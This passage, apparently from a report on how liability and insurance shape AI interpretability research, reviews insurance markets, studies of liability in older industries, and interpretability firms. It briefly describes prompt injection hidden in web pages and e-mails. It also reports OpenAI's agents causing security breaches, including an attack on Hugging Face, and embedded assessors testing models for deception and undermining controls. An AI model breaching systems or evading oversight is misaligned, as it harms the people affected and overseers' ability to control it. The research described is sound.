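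It is disputed whether this has prevented many attacks. Trout and colleagues compare insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes on claims and related legal costs. The gap between the quarter of cyber insurers with the lowest ratios and the quarter with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during a surge in ransomware. They think this shows the value of careful underwriting and prevention. But ranking insurers by their losses guarantees a gap between the best and the worst, and luck alone could widen it in a bad year. An insurer can also lower its losses by turning away risky customers without making them safer.

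Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This is more direct evidence, although companies that buy insurance may have been improving their security anyway. They acknowledge that most scholars remain sceptical, partly because insurance can encourage criminals by making victims more likely to pay.

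The kind of evidence that cyber insurers reward matters more for interpretability than how many attacks they prevent. An insurer can check from outside whether a company has installed a security measure, and claims records can show whether companies with that measure lose less. The insurer does not need to know why the company's software contains bugs. Cyber insurers have also shown little interest in detailed explanations after an attack, and they often let lawyers control the investigation.

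### Insurance for AI in 2026

Most AI risk is still in policies that do not mention AI. Trout and colleagues put this "silent" share at more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. An insurer in this position charges nothing extra for the risk, so it cannot reward a careful developer by charging less for it.

Insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. The standard definition covers any machine-learning system that can create content, so it applies equally to a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that moves money.

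These exclusions may increase the value of interpretability for preventing accidents. Under strict liability, a developer without insurance has to pay for the harm it causes, so it gains from knowing its risk unless it is too poor to pay. An exclusion also means that the people the developer injures may get nothing.

A few insurers now sell AI-specific insurance, either as an addition to a cyber policy or on its own. It can cover invented answers, data leaks, copyright infringement and damage to the customer's reputation. Trout and colleagues describe it as expensive and scarce, with limits of up to $50 million, and say the largest corporate users will need ten to a hundred times that.

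#### Anthropic's share offering

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published the filing for its first public sale of shares, in which it warned that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). Anthropic added that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

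Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not show that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. The filing also contains firmer evidence that the company's losses could exceed its insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the company has promised to reimburse some losses without an upper limit. The settlement alone was 30 times the largest limit that Trout and colleagues report for specialist AI policies.

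A developer as large as Anthropic carries much of its own risk. It reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, and a $50 million policy would equal about 0.3% of that. Such a policy can do little to weaken the company's incentive to understand its models, and a discount on it would do little to strengthen that incentive. The few companies that can afford to study the inside of the largest models are the ones for which the current insurance market matters least.

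### What underwriters ask for

Underwriters, the people who decide whom an insurer covers and at what price, are still working out what to ask about AI. Trout and colleagues wrote their 2026 report with staff from several insurers and brokers, and it contains a long list of suggested questions:

- whether the system deals with customers, and whether it acts or only recommends
- who manages AI risk in the company, and how well they understand it
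- which filters, access limits and human checks surround the model
- where the training data came from
- what the company's tests found before release, and what incidents and near misses it has recorded since

None of these requires anyone to know how the model computed an answer. In Winters's case, for example, an underwriter might have asked how often ChatGPT missed medical emergencies in tests, and whether anything made it stop and refer the user to a doctor.

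Trout and colleagues want insurers to add regular technical tests, because a questionnaire cannot keep up with models that change every few months. Some tests would measure how often a system fails in normal use. In others, called red teaming, experts would try to make it fail as badly as possible. These would supply the main terms in a suggested price formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

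Red teaming helps estimate severity, and tests of normal use help estimate probability. Exposure is how much the customer uses the AI. The next two terms adjust the price for the system's features and its industry. The accumulation term covers the risk that many customers will claim at once, which is serious because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of corporate use.

Interpretability could improve insurers' estimates of the probability of a loss if it found failures that tests miss. It could also help them assess accumulation by showing whether customers who use different products depend on the same flawed part of one model. But in their chapters on underwriting and pricing, Trout and colleagues name no insurer that gives a discount for interpretability, and they do not recommend such a discount.

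These sources mostly describe what insurers should do, so they are weaker evidence than a survey of actual policies would be. An individual insurer may have taken such research into account when negotiating with a large developer. The report's lead writer also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in testing and certification and maintains AIUC-1, one of the standards the report compares.

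#### Standards

Insurers can save time by relying on an outside standard. AIUC-1 is the most demanding of the four standards that Trout and colleagues compare, at least on performance. To prevent invented answers, it requires companies to use safeguards, such as filters that check whether sources support an answer, and to pass tests by an independent party. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires companies to plan how they will verify their systems but sets no benchmark.

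The framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology comes closest to requiring interpretability, because it lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But it is voluntary, and a company can follow this part without a mechanistic explanation, for instance by documenting the model and helping users understand its output. Trout and colleagues expect American courts to pay more attention to this framework than to ISO 42001, so insurers may come to favour it too.

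One discount proposed by Trout and colleagues shows that insurers may want security guarantees instead of explanations. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an e-mail in the hope that an AI agent will obey them. Some defences try to recognise these instructions, but a clever attacker can get past them. Another defence, CaMeL, separates the agent's commands from the data it reads, so that certain attacks cannot work however the model interprets the text. Trout and colleagues think insurers should charge companies less for having this stronger guarantee, so a company would earn the discount by making its security depend less on the model's internals.

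#### Disputes over claims

Explanations might be worth more to insurers after an accident, but even then insurers can often do without them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because one fault could affect thousands of customers. Someone then has to decide whether a harmful answer came from the model or from the customer's changes to it, as when an app company and a model's developer argue over who should pay. Rerunning the unmodified model will often answer that question.

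A similar question is how many losses occurred. Suppose a policy pays at most $5 million per loss, and a chatbot's answers injure 20 people who are each owed $1 million. The insurer pays $5 million if the injuries count as one loss and $20 million if they count as 20. Evidence that the answers had the same internal cause could be worth up to $15 million to the insurer.

Here interpretability provides evidence but does not make the chatbot safer. Insurers can also avoid needing that evidence by writing clearer contracts. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss. They think using interpretability to investigate accidents is unlikely to be practical soon, because researchers disagree about how reliable the tools are and developers would have to give outsiders extensive access to their models.

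### When a premium would reward understanding

The chatbot's free test catches four flaws in five, so a chatbot that passes it still has a 4.8% chance of a flaw. A fair premium is 0.048 × $50 million, or about $2.4 million. If interpretability could prove the chatbot sound, and the insurer accepted the proof, the premium would fall to almost nothing, a discount of nearly $2.4 million.

If the insurer instead set prices with the imperfect method from the earlier example, which misses some flaws and raises some false alarms, insuring the chatbot would cost about $0.5 million without an alarm and about $14.3 million with one. Even the higher premium is less than the cost of retraining, so the developer would pay it and leave the chatbot as it was. The expected premium would still be $2.4 million. A risk-averse developer would rather not use the method, because it would create classification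 risk without preventing any injuries.

The insurer might want the method anyway. About 87% of the chatbots that pass the test would raise no alarm, and an insurer that could identify them could charge their developers much less than its rivals could. The rivals would be left with the chatbots most likely to cause harm. Competition could therefore lead insurers to pay for interpretability to choose their customers, even when it did not help those customers fix anything.

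An insurer needs to be able to trust a developer's interpretability findings. A developer can study its model in many ways and show the insurer only the flattering results. The insurer could treat a missing result as bad news if it knew which studies the developer had run, but it may not know. Independent researchers with access to the model would solve this, and Trout and colleagues recommend lower premiums for companies that give evaluators deeper access. Developers may still refuse, to protect their trade secrets. Insurers could more easily base coverage on a result that an outsider can reproduce on a copy of the model than on a persuasive report.

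The insurer also needs to know that interpretability findings predict losses better than cheaper tests do. Property insurers charge less in towns with good fire services because a long record of fires shows that these services reduce damage. To build a similar record for interpretability, insurers would have to collect findings from many models and compare them with later claims, including claims against models that had passed the usual tests. Useful claims data can take more than a year to arrive, and developers may have replaced the models by then. A single insurer would see too few serious accidents to learn much, so insurers would probably have to share their data, or developers would have to insure each other as nuclear plant operators do.

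Most customers for AI insurance could not supply such findings themselves, because they build products on someone else's model, or use those products, and usually cannot see inside the model. A discount would affect research only if these companies began to prefer models that were cheaper to insure and spent enough for developers to notice.

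## What liability did to safety research in other industries

Nobody has measured how liability affects spending on interpretability, but economists have measured how it affected research in manufacturing and medicine. Most of their studies count research budgets or patents, which cover much more than research into why accidents happen. A company can patent a better saw guard without learning anything new about how people lose fingers. The studies also mostly compare companies that expected to pay more for accidents with those that expected to pay less, so they show more about the value of research for preventing accidents than about its value as evidence in legal disputes.

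### Manufacturers in the 1980s

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Viscusi and Moore studied large American manufacturers between 1984 and 1987, using the cost of product liability insurance to measure the liability they faced. At the average cost in the sample, companies spent 15% more on research, relative to sales, than they would have without liability. At very high costs, liability reduced research spending relative to sales.

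The reversal makes sense because a company can reduce its liability either by making a product safer or by no longer selling it. Viscusi cites the drug company G. D. Searle, which spent $1.5 million in one year defending four lawsuits over a contraceptive device, Copper-7. Searle won all four, but annual sales of the device were only $11 million, so the company dropped it. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, reports that ten industry groups were at or near the turning point in the mid-1980s.

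The 15% may exaggerate what liability achieved. New products can attract lawsuits, so companies might have high liability costs because they do a lot of research. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that causality is difficult to sort out and reports that he and Moore also found higher liability costs relative to sales in industries with rapid technological change. *The impact of changing liability standards on new product introduction*, which used data on whole industries, found that research spending fell as producers' liability rose.

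A 1987 survey by the consultancy Egon Zehnder of 101 senior executives at the largest American public companies supports the more positive result. According to Geistfeld, over half of the companies had increased research spending because of liability, and over half had added safety features. About a fifth had decided against introducing new products. Executives in the 1980s had good reason to complain about lawsuits, so their admission that lawsuits had led to more research is fairly credible.

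Neither the survey nor the insurance data show how much of the extra research went into finding the causes of accidents. But Viscusi and Moore found that liability was more strongly linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. They connect this to the growing number of claims that a product's design was defective. If they are right, companies funded research on whatever claimants were attacking. Claims over a chatbot's missing safeguards would then encourage research on safeguards, and interpretability would benefit only if it helped developers build them.

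### Doctors and the devices they buy

Liability can also affect a developer through its customers. Twenty-five American states changed their laws between 1985 and 2005 on whether to cap damages for pain and suffering and other harm with no market price. Most of these laws covered injury claims in general, but they mattered to doctors because such damages make up a large part of malpractice awards.

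Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, compared medical-device patenting in each state with and without a cap on damages, using the other states to allow for national trends. Caps reduced patenting by about 14%, or roughly four patents a year in a typical state, and most of the drop came after five years. The effect was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics. It was small in dentistry and optics, and caps had no effect on patents for non-medical measuring instruments.

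In their explanation, a doctor who chooses a device weighs its benefit to the patient, b, against the risk r of a bad outcome and the cost H that such an outcome would bring the doctor through malpractice claims. The doctor prefers the device with the highest

b − rH

Suppose a new device is worth $1,000 less to the average patient than the old one but reduces the risk of a bad outcome by two percentage points. The doctor will choose it if H, the doctor's cost from a bad outcome, is more than $50,000, because 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000. If a cap lowers H to $40,000, the doctor goes back to the old device and the new device's inventor loses a customer. Caps also make doctors more willing to try risky devices with large benefits, but in practice this effect was smaller than the loss of defensive purchases.

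A hospital that has to pay for a chatbot's mistakes might similarly prefer a model whose developer understands it well. But the devices that Galasso and Luo describe did not depend on new explanations of what went wrong. One helps surgeons deliver a baby whose head is stuck in the mother's pelvis during a caesarean, a problem surgeons already knew about. Caps on damages also had no significant effect on the most valuable fifth of patents, measured by citations from later patents. Defensive buying seems to have funded useful improvements more than breakthroughs, and a method that reliably explained a large model would be a breakthrough.

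More patents did not necessarily mean fewer injuries either. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked several reforms, including caps of this kind, to fewer deaths from non-traffic accidents. They estimated that tort reform prevented about 24,000 deaths over two decades.

### Suppliers that stopped selling

Medical implants are the clearest example of an industry where liability led to less research. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. A growing number of suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of any kind, including those that made heart valves and pacemakers.

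Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants to isolate the effect on other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which served the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. This suggests that the shortage of materials, rather than patients losing faith in implants, was the main cause.

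The suppliers' own research on polymers did not noticeably decline, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of their market, so other customers still made the research worthwhile. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patenting recovered over the next four to five years.

Like DuPont, an AI developer sells one general-purpose product to many industries, and Galasso and Luo mention AI as a field where the same thing could happen. If lawsuits over health apps cost a developer more than the apps brought in, it could forbid medical uses of its model. It would probably continue interpretability research that helped its other products, while research on safe medical chatbots suffered.

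But an exemption like the one from 1998 would work less well for AI. DuPont sold a raw material and left implant makers to find out whether it was safe in a jaw, which they could do by testing the polymer themselves. The maker of a health app usually cannot see inside the model it uses, so exempting the developer would leave the liability with a company that cannot do the research.

### Device makers in the middle of a lawsuit

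*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading medical-device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, totaling more than 215,000 individual cases. While the litigation was active, about seven years on average, the company was about 40% less likely to apply to the Food and Drug Administration for approval of a new product in the same category as the one being litigated. Competitors also applied less often in that category, but applications in other categories did not decline.

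The companies' patenting did not slow down, and the share of patents related to safety rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation before returning to its earlier level. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring safety research separately. Galasso and Luo counted a patent as safety-related if its title or abstract contained words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" or "failure". This measure includes inventions that fix a problem, whether or not the inventor had worked out the cause. It misses research that companies keep secret, which may include their most embarrassing findings.

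New devices also seem to have become safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the problems reported for devices that companies introduced during a lawsuit, and a smaller share still for devices they introduced afterwards. This shows that the reported problems became less severe, but there are no figures on how often people used each device, so it is unclear whether accidents became rarer.

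Companies may have delayed some of these improvements. Applications recovered only after a lawsuit ended, however long it lasted, which would be odd if the companies had only needed time to develop a safer product. Lawyers warn clients that claimants may use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that companies worry about this. An AI developer can change its model without launching a new product, so it may not wait as long, but it has the same reason not to disclose why it made the change.

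The study also shows how claimants find cases without an explanation of why a device failed. The FDA collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions and puts most of them in a public database. But between 1999 and 2019 it let some manufacturers file summaries that it did not publish, which covered 5.8 million incidents. Lawsuits became more likely as the number of public reports grew, but unpublished reports made no difference. Lawyers apparently needed to see a pattern of failures, but did not need to know the cause.

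### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation, unlike the rules in the studies so far, removes the need to explain an accident. Before 1911, an American worker hurt on the job generally had to prove that the employer was negligent. Even then, the employer could escape liability by showing that the worker had accepted the risk or been careless too, or that a fellow worker was to blame. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states replaced this system with fixed payments for any injury that arose from the job.

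Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that before workers' compensation laws, the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings, counting the many families that got nothing. Under the new laws, the injured side no longer had to explain much, and employers in most states made payments worth between two and eight years' earnings. In a 1915 survey in Ohio, fewer than 3% of bereaved families received no money.

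This resembles a move from the baseline, where the claimant must provide the explanation, to strict liability. In the chatbot example, that move made research more valuable to the developer. Employers should likewise have had more reason to prevent accidents, if their insurance premiums reflected their safety records. Fishback and Kantor describe early premiums as somewhat based on risk.

#### Factories and coal mines

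Deaths fell in manufacturing after the change but rose in coal mining. Reporting is unlikely to explain the increase, because a death can't be exaggerated to claim benefits the way a sore back can.

Fishback and Kantor suggest that preventing accidents cost employers more in mines than in factories. A factory owner could put a guard on a machine and watch whether people used it. Miners often worked in separate underground rooms, where a foreman might see them once a day. Much of their safety depended on whether they stopped digging to prop up the roof, which earned them nothing because the company paid them by the ton. Mine owners may have found it cheaper to pay for deaths than to supervise every room. Miners who knew that their families would receive more money may also have taken slightly bigger risks. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Shavell's model of strict liability.

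Viscusi and Moore (1989), in *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation*, estimated that workplace death rates in the United States would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal figures on deaths by occupation. Every state had a compensation scheme by the 1980s, so they inferred what would happen without one from differences in benefits. Their estimate is therefore less direct than a comparison of the same industry before and after a new law. It also averages over many kinds of work, so it does not contradict the result for coal mines seventy years earlier.

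An AI developer resembles the factory owner in some ways and the mine owner in others. It controls its model at least as closely as a factory owner controls a machine, and a single correction reaches every user. But finding out what to correct may be expensive, which would make the developer more like the mine owner. Users can also take precautions, such as calling a doctor. They are less likely than miners to grow careless because they expect compensation, since few people will risk a blood clot to collect damages.

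#### Who studied the causes

Workplace deaths can fall without research into their causes, since a factory owner who buys a machine guard only has to know that it works. But some companies that paid for accidents did fund such research. One was Travelers, an insurer that sold workers' compensation policies. Its employee Herbert Heinrich classified 75,000 accidents in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), using insurance claims and factory records. He blamed 88% of them on unsafe acts by people and 10% on unsafe conditions. Later safety researchers criticised these figures, partly because the records, though cheap to use, came from supervisors who had reason to blame the worker.

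Public bodies did much of the more fundamental work. After explosions killed hundreds of American coal miners in 1907, Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910. Many mine operators doubted that coal dust could explode without gas, and the bureau proved them wrong by blowing up dust in an experimental mine near Pittsburgh. No single mine owner had much reason to pay for that experiment, because every competitor could use the result. In 1970 Congress set up the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which researches the causes of work hazards. The Cato Institute (1997) lists it alongside workers' compensation as part of the American safety system.

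The Bureau of Mines opened before most states had passed workers' compensation laws, when injured miners still had to prove negligence. Employers had not done this research under the negligence system, so workers' compensation did not push it out of companies and into government.

### The vaccine injury programme

The American programme for vaccine injuries is a better test of the argument because it removed most of the manufacturers' liability and because scientists disputed whether vaccines had caused the injuries.

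According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), lawsuits against the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, rose from nine in total between 1978 and 1981 to more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Parents blamed the vaccine for seizures and brain damage. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Viscusi and Moore found that research declines at very high levels of liability such as this.

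Congress responded in 1986 with a law creating a compensation programme, which opened in 1988. Families claim against the federal government instead of the manufacturer, and officials called special masters decide the claims without asking whether anyone was at fault.

#### Presumed injuries

The programme relies on a table that lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon the first symptoms must appear. For example, it has listed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, for tetanus vaccines if it begins within four hours. If a claim matches the table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something else did.

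A family whose claim does not match the table must prove causation, but it does not have to identify the mechanism. In *Knudsen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (1994), a federal appeals court held that requiring proof of specific biological mechanisms would be inconsistent with the programme's purpose. The family must show a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of events and suitable timing. The programme's record strongly supports the first premise, because special masters have decided thousands of claims about injuries that medicine could not fully explain.

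#### A flat levy and limits on lawsuits

A tax on each dose pays for the awards. The original rates differed between vaccines, from 6 cents for diphtheria and tetanus to $4.56 for DTP. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed at $2.25. Under either system, a manufacturer that made its DTP vaccine safer than a competitor's still paid the same tax per dose. The tax works like the flat insurance premium in the chatbot example, under which research had no prevention value.

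Families could still sue a manufacturer after going through the programme, but the law barred claims over side effects that were unavoidable in a properly made vaccine with proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz*, the parents of a girl who developed seizures after a DTP vaccination in 1992 argued that the manufacturer should have designed a safer vaccine. The Supreme Court held that the law barred all such claims. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that nobody would then ensure manufacturers kept up with scientific progress when designing vaccines. The majority thought the FDA and other federal agencies would do this.

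The law therefore removed both kinds of legal value for manufacturers. They no longer needed an explanation to defend most claims, and preventing injuries saved them little in compensation. Their remaining reasons to study side effects were regulation, reputation and the risk of claims over manufacturing faults or warnings. The argument's third premise fits this case better than the others here because the law combined a flat levy with limits on lawsuits, not because it presumed causation. Workers' compensation also paid without proof of fault, but employers with many accidents could expect higher premiums.

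#### Who paid for the research

If the argument is right, manufacturers would have done less research after 1988 into whether their vaccines caused injuries, and perhaps nobody would have taken over that research. There are no public figures for what manufacturers spent on it before and after that year, so it is hard to check whether they did less, but it is easier to see what the government did.

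The 1986 law required the health department to commission evidence reviews from the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government. It also required doctors to report certain injuries, and in 1990 federal agencies set up a national reporting system. That year, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began linking vaccination records with patients' medical records from large health plans. During the 1990s, the National Institutes of Health paid for large trials in Italy and Sweden of new whooping cough vaccines that caused fewer reactions.

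Governments had paid for the best-known studies of DTP's side effects before the programme existed. In the late 1970s, the FDA funded a study of reactions to the vaccine at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the British government commissioned a national study of brain disease in young children. Liability had not produced these studies. The programme seems to have expanded research that was already mostly public, rather than shifted it from companies to public bodies.

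The programme also gave the government its own reason to look for causes, since it was now the defendant in every claim. In 2010 Atanasoff and colleagues, doctors who worked for the programme, reviewed 13 claims from people with long-lasting shoulder pain after a vaccination. They proposed that the needle had gone in too high and put vaccine into the tissue around the joint. The government added this injury to the table in 2017. Nurses can avoid it by injecting lower in the arm, so the finding helped prevent injuries as well as decide claims. The doctors could see the pattern because one organisation had received all the claims.

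In 2006 Samuel Berkovic, an Australian neurologist, and his colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain disease had been blamed on a whooping cough vaccine. Eleven had a mutation in the gene SCN1A, which causes a severe form of epilepsy. The government used the mutation to contest claims, and in *Stone v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2012) an appeals court accepted that it was the sole cause of two children's epilepsy. A mechanistic explanation therefore still had considerable value as evidence under a rebuttable presumption, but more for the government than for the companies that made the vaccines.

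Public funding still left gaps in the research after the programme had been paying claims for over twenty years. In *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012), the Institute of Medicine examined 158 combinations of a vaccine and a possible injury. The evidence convincingly supported a causal link for 14 of them and was inadequate to decide either way for 135. Nearly all of the 14 conclusions relied on evidence about mechanisms, such as vaccine virus in a patient's tissue, because the injuries were too rare for statistics to show whether the vaccine had caused them.

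The levy could have funded more research, but the law reserved it for compensation and running costs. In *Funding Postauthorization Vaccine-Safety Science* (2024), Daniel Salmon and colleagues proposed that Congress let researchers use some of the roughly $4 billion that had accumulated.

Galasso and Luo cite a 2004 study by the economist Amy Finkelstein, which found that three policies encouraging the use of existing vaccines led to 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new ones. One was the injury programme, which limited liability. The others were a recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a decision that Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, would pay for flu vaccinations. These two increased sales directly, so the result does not show what the limits on liability achieved alone. Clinical trials of a new vaccine also usually involve too few people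 to reveal very rare injuries.

### How much of this applies to AI

Four conditions affected who did the research in these industries: whether anyone could identify the cause of an accident, whether similar accidents happened repeatedly, whether a public body investigated them, and whether competitors could copy the results.

| Case | Finding the cause | Similar accidents | Public investigator | Copying by competitors |
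|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory machines | Usually easy | Frequent | State inspectors, later federal agencies | Easy |
| Coal mines | Easy for roof falls, disputed for explosions | Frequent | Bureau of Mines from 1910 | Easy |
| Medical devices | Often possible by examining the device | Frequent once a design fails | FDA | Possible, though patents limit it |
| Vaccines | Hard for rare injuries | Rare, but spread over millions of doses | FDA and Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Easy for findings about side effects |
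| Chatbots | Hard inside the model, easier from outside | Likely, because many people use the same model | No close equivalent in the US | Easy for published methods, harder for findings about one model |

Chatbots are most like vaccines in the first two respects. Some injuries will be rare and have other possible causes, as Winters's blood clots do, but so many people use a popular model that even a rare failure will recur. Someone with access to all the cases might discover a pattern, as the doctors at the vaccine programme did with shoulder injuries. At present the developer has the logs, and each claimant has only his own. Researchers also have less time to trace a failure, because developers soon replace their models, whereas children received much the same DTP vaccine for decades.

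AI differs from all of the older cases because it has no public investigator. California requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents, which include events such as a loss of control over a model but not bad medical advice to one user. If the law gave developers less reason to study their models, no American agency could take over the work the way federal agencies did with vaccines. Outside researchers would need money and access to the internals of commercial models, whereas vaccine researchers could learn a lot from hospital records.

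Copying by competitors may discourage AI developers from funding safety research less than it discouraged mine owners. Competitors can use a published interpretability method, but a finding about which parts of one company's model produce false reassurance may be of little use to a competitor whose model produces it in a different way. The company that pays for such a finding keeps most of the benefit, including any improvement to its product.

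## What companies pay interpretability researchers for

Interpretability companies mostly offer their customers better products. This matters for the argument's fourth premise, that legal value makes up enough of the total value of understanding a model to affect research budgets. There are no public figures for what the largest AI developers spend on interpretability, but investors, sellers and buyers have publicly explained some of their decisions.

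### Who has paid, and how much

Goodfire, a start-up in San Francisco, sells interpretability tools and research. It raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, from investors that included Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this kind of research "among the best bets" for making opaque networks understandable and steerable, in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* (2025). Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, which led the round, hoped Goodfire would help businesses understand and control their AI systems. The Arc Institute, an early partner, had already used Goodfire's tools to extract biological concepts from Evo 2, its model of DNA.

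In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. By then it was also working with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. It sells its platform for two main uses, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* (2026). The first is building models, which includes finding out what a model is learning, correcting its faults and monitoring it in use. For example, Goodfire used interpretability to guide the training of a language model and halved the rate at which the model made things up. The second is scientific discovery. Goodfire examined the internals of a biological model made by Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

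A laboratory would pay for new biomarkers under any liability rule. It is harder to tell whether liability motivates the work on made-up answers, because a chatbot that invents fewer medical facts is a better product and also gives fewer people a reason to sue.

Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. They considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale.

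The breaches gave OpenAI several reasons to want to understand its models. It had to stop its agents from repeating them and reassure the public, and it might have had to compensate the companies the agents had broken into. In buying Goodfire, OpenAI would also have acquired its staff, customers and future research, so we cannot tell from the price how much it would have paid just for an explanation of the breaches.

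Two smaller companies advertise something closer to evidence. GeekWire reports that Resect AI has raised $25 million for technology that monitors the inside of a language model as it writes and intervenes before a made-up answer appears. Resect calls its product an "accountability layer" and says customers will be able to audit a model's behaviour as well as change it, according to Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding*.

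Guide Labs builds models that are meant to be interpretable from the start. It closed a $9 million seed round, according to Pulse 2.0's *Guide Labs*. In June 2026 it introduced Clarity, a tool that shows which part of a prompt is responsible for the output, according to its *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*. That information is close to what Bathaee's investment fund would need for its fraud claim, but the fund would need to have been using such a model before the dispute arose.

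Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have interpretability teams. Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He mainly wanted to detect dangerous tendencies, such as deception, before models became much more powerful, and he hoped interpretability would reliably find most problems in models by 2027. He also gave a commercial reason. Some businesses cannot use opaque models because the law requires them to explain certain decisions, such as those about mortgages. Anthropic would try to gain an advantage in industries that value explanations.

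### Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI

The sale did not happen, but Goodfire agreed to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards.

Only Goodfire's assignment focuses on the models' internals. Its researchers will monitor training runs, help with debugging and work on alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend). Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If so, OpenAI is using Goodfire to build better and safer models, and evidence for outsiders is a by-product.

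The other three will rely more on tests and records. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.

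All this access comes with limits on what the assessors can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove trade secrets and other non-public information from its report. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

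Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, after details of the attack on Hugging Face came out. Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training".

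These restrictions also reduce what an injured person could learn from the published reports. Winters's lawyers built much of their case from public documents. They could ask for the unredacted reports in discovery, though a court might restrict who sees them. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would make it hard for OpenAI to claim later that nobody senior knew about them. There is no sign that OpenAI wrote the terms with lawsuits in mind, since concerns about security and trade secrets could explain them equally well.

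### The reasons companies give

The public reasons for all this spending fall into a few groups, which overlap.

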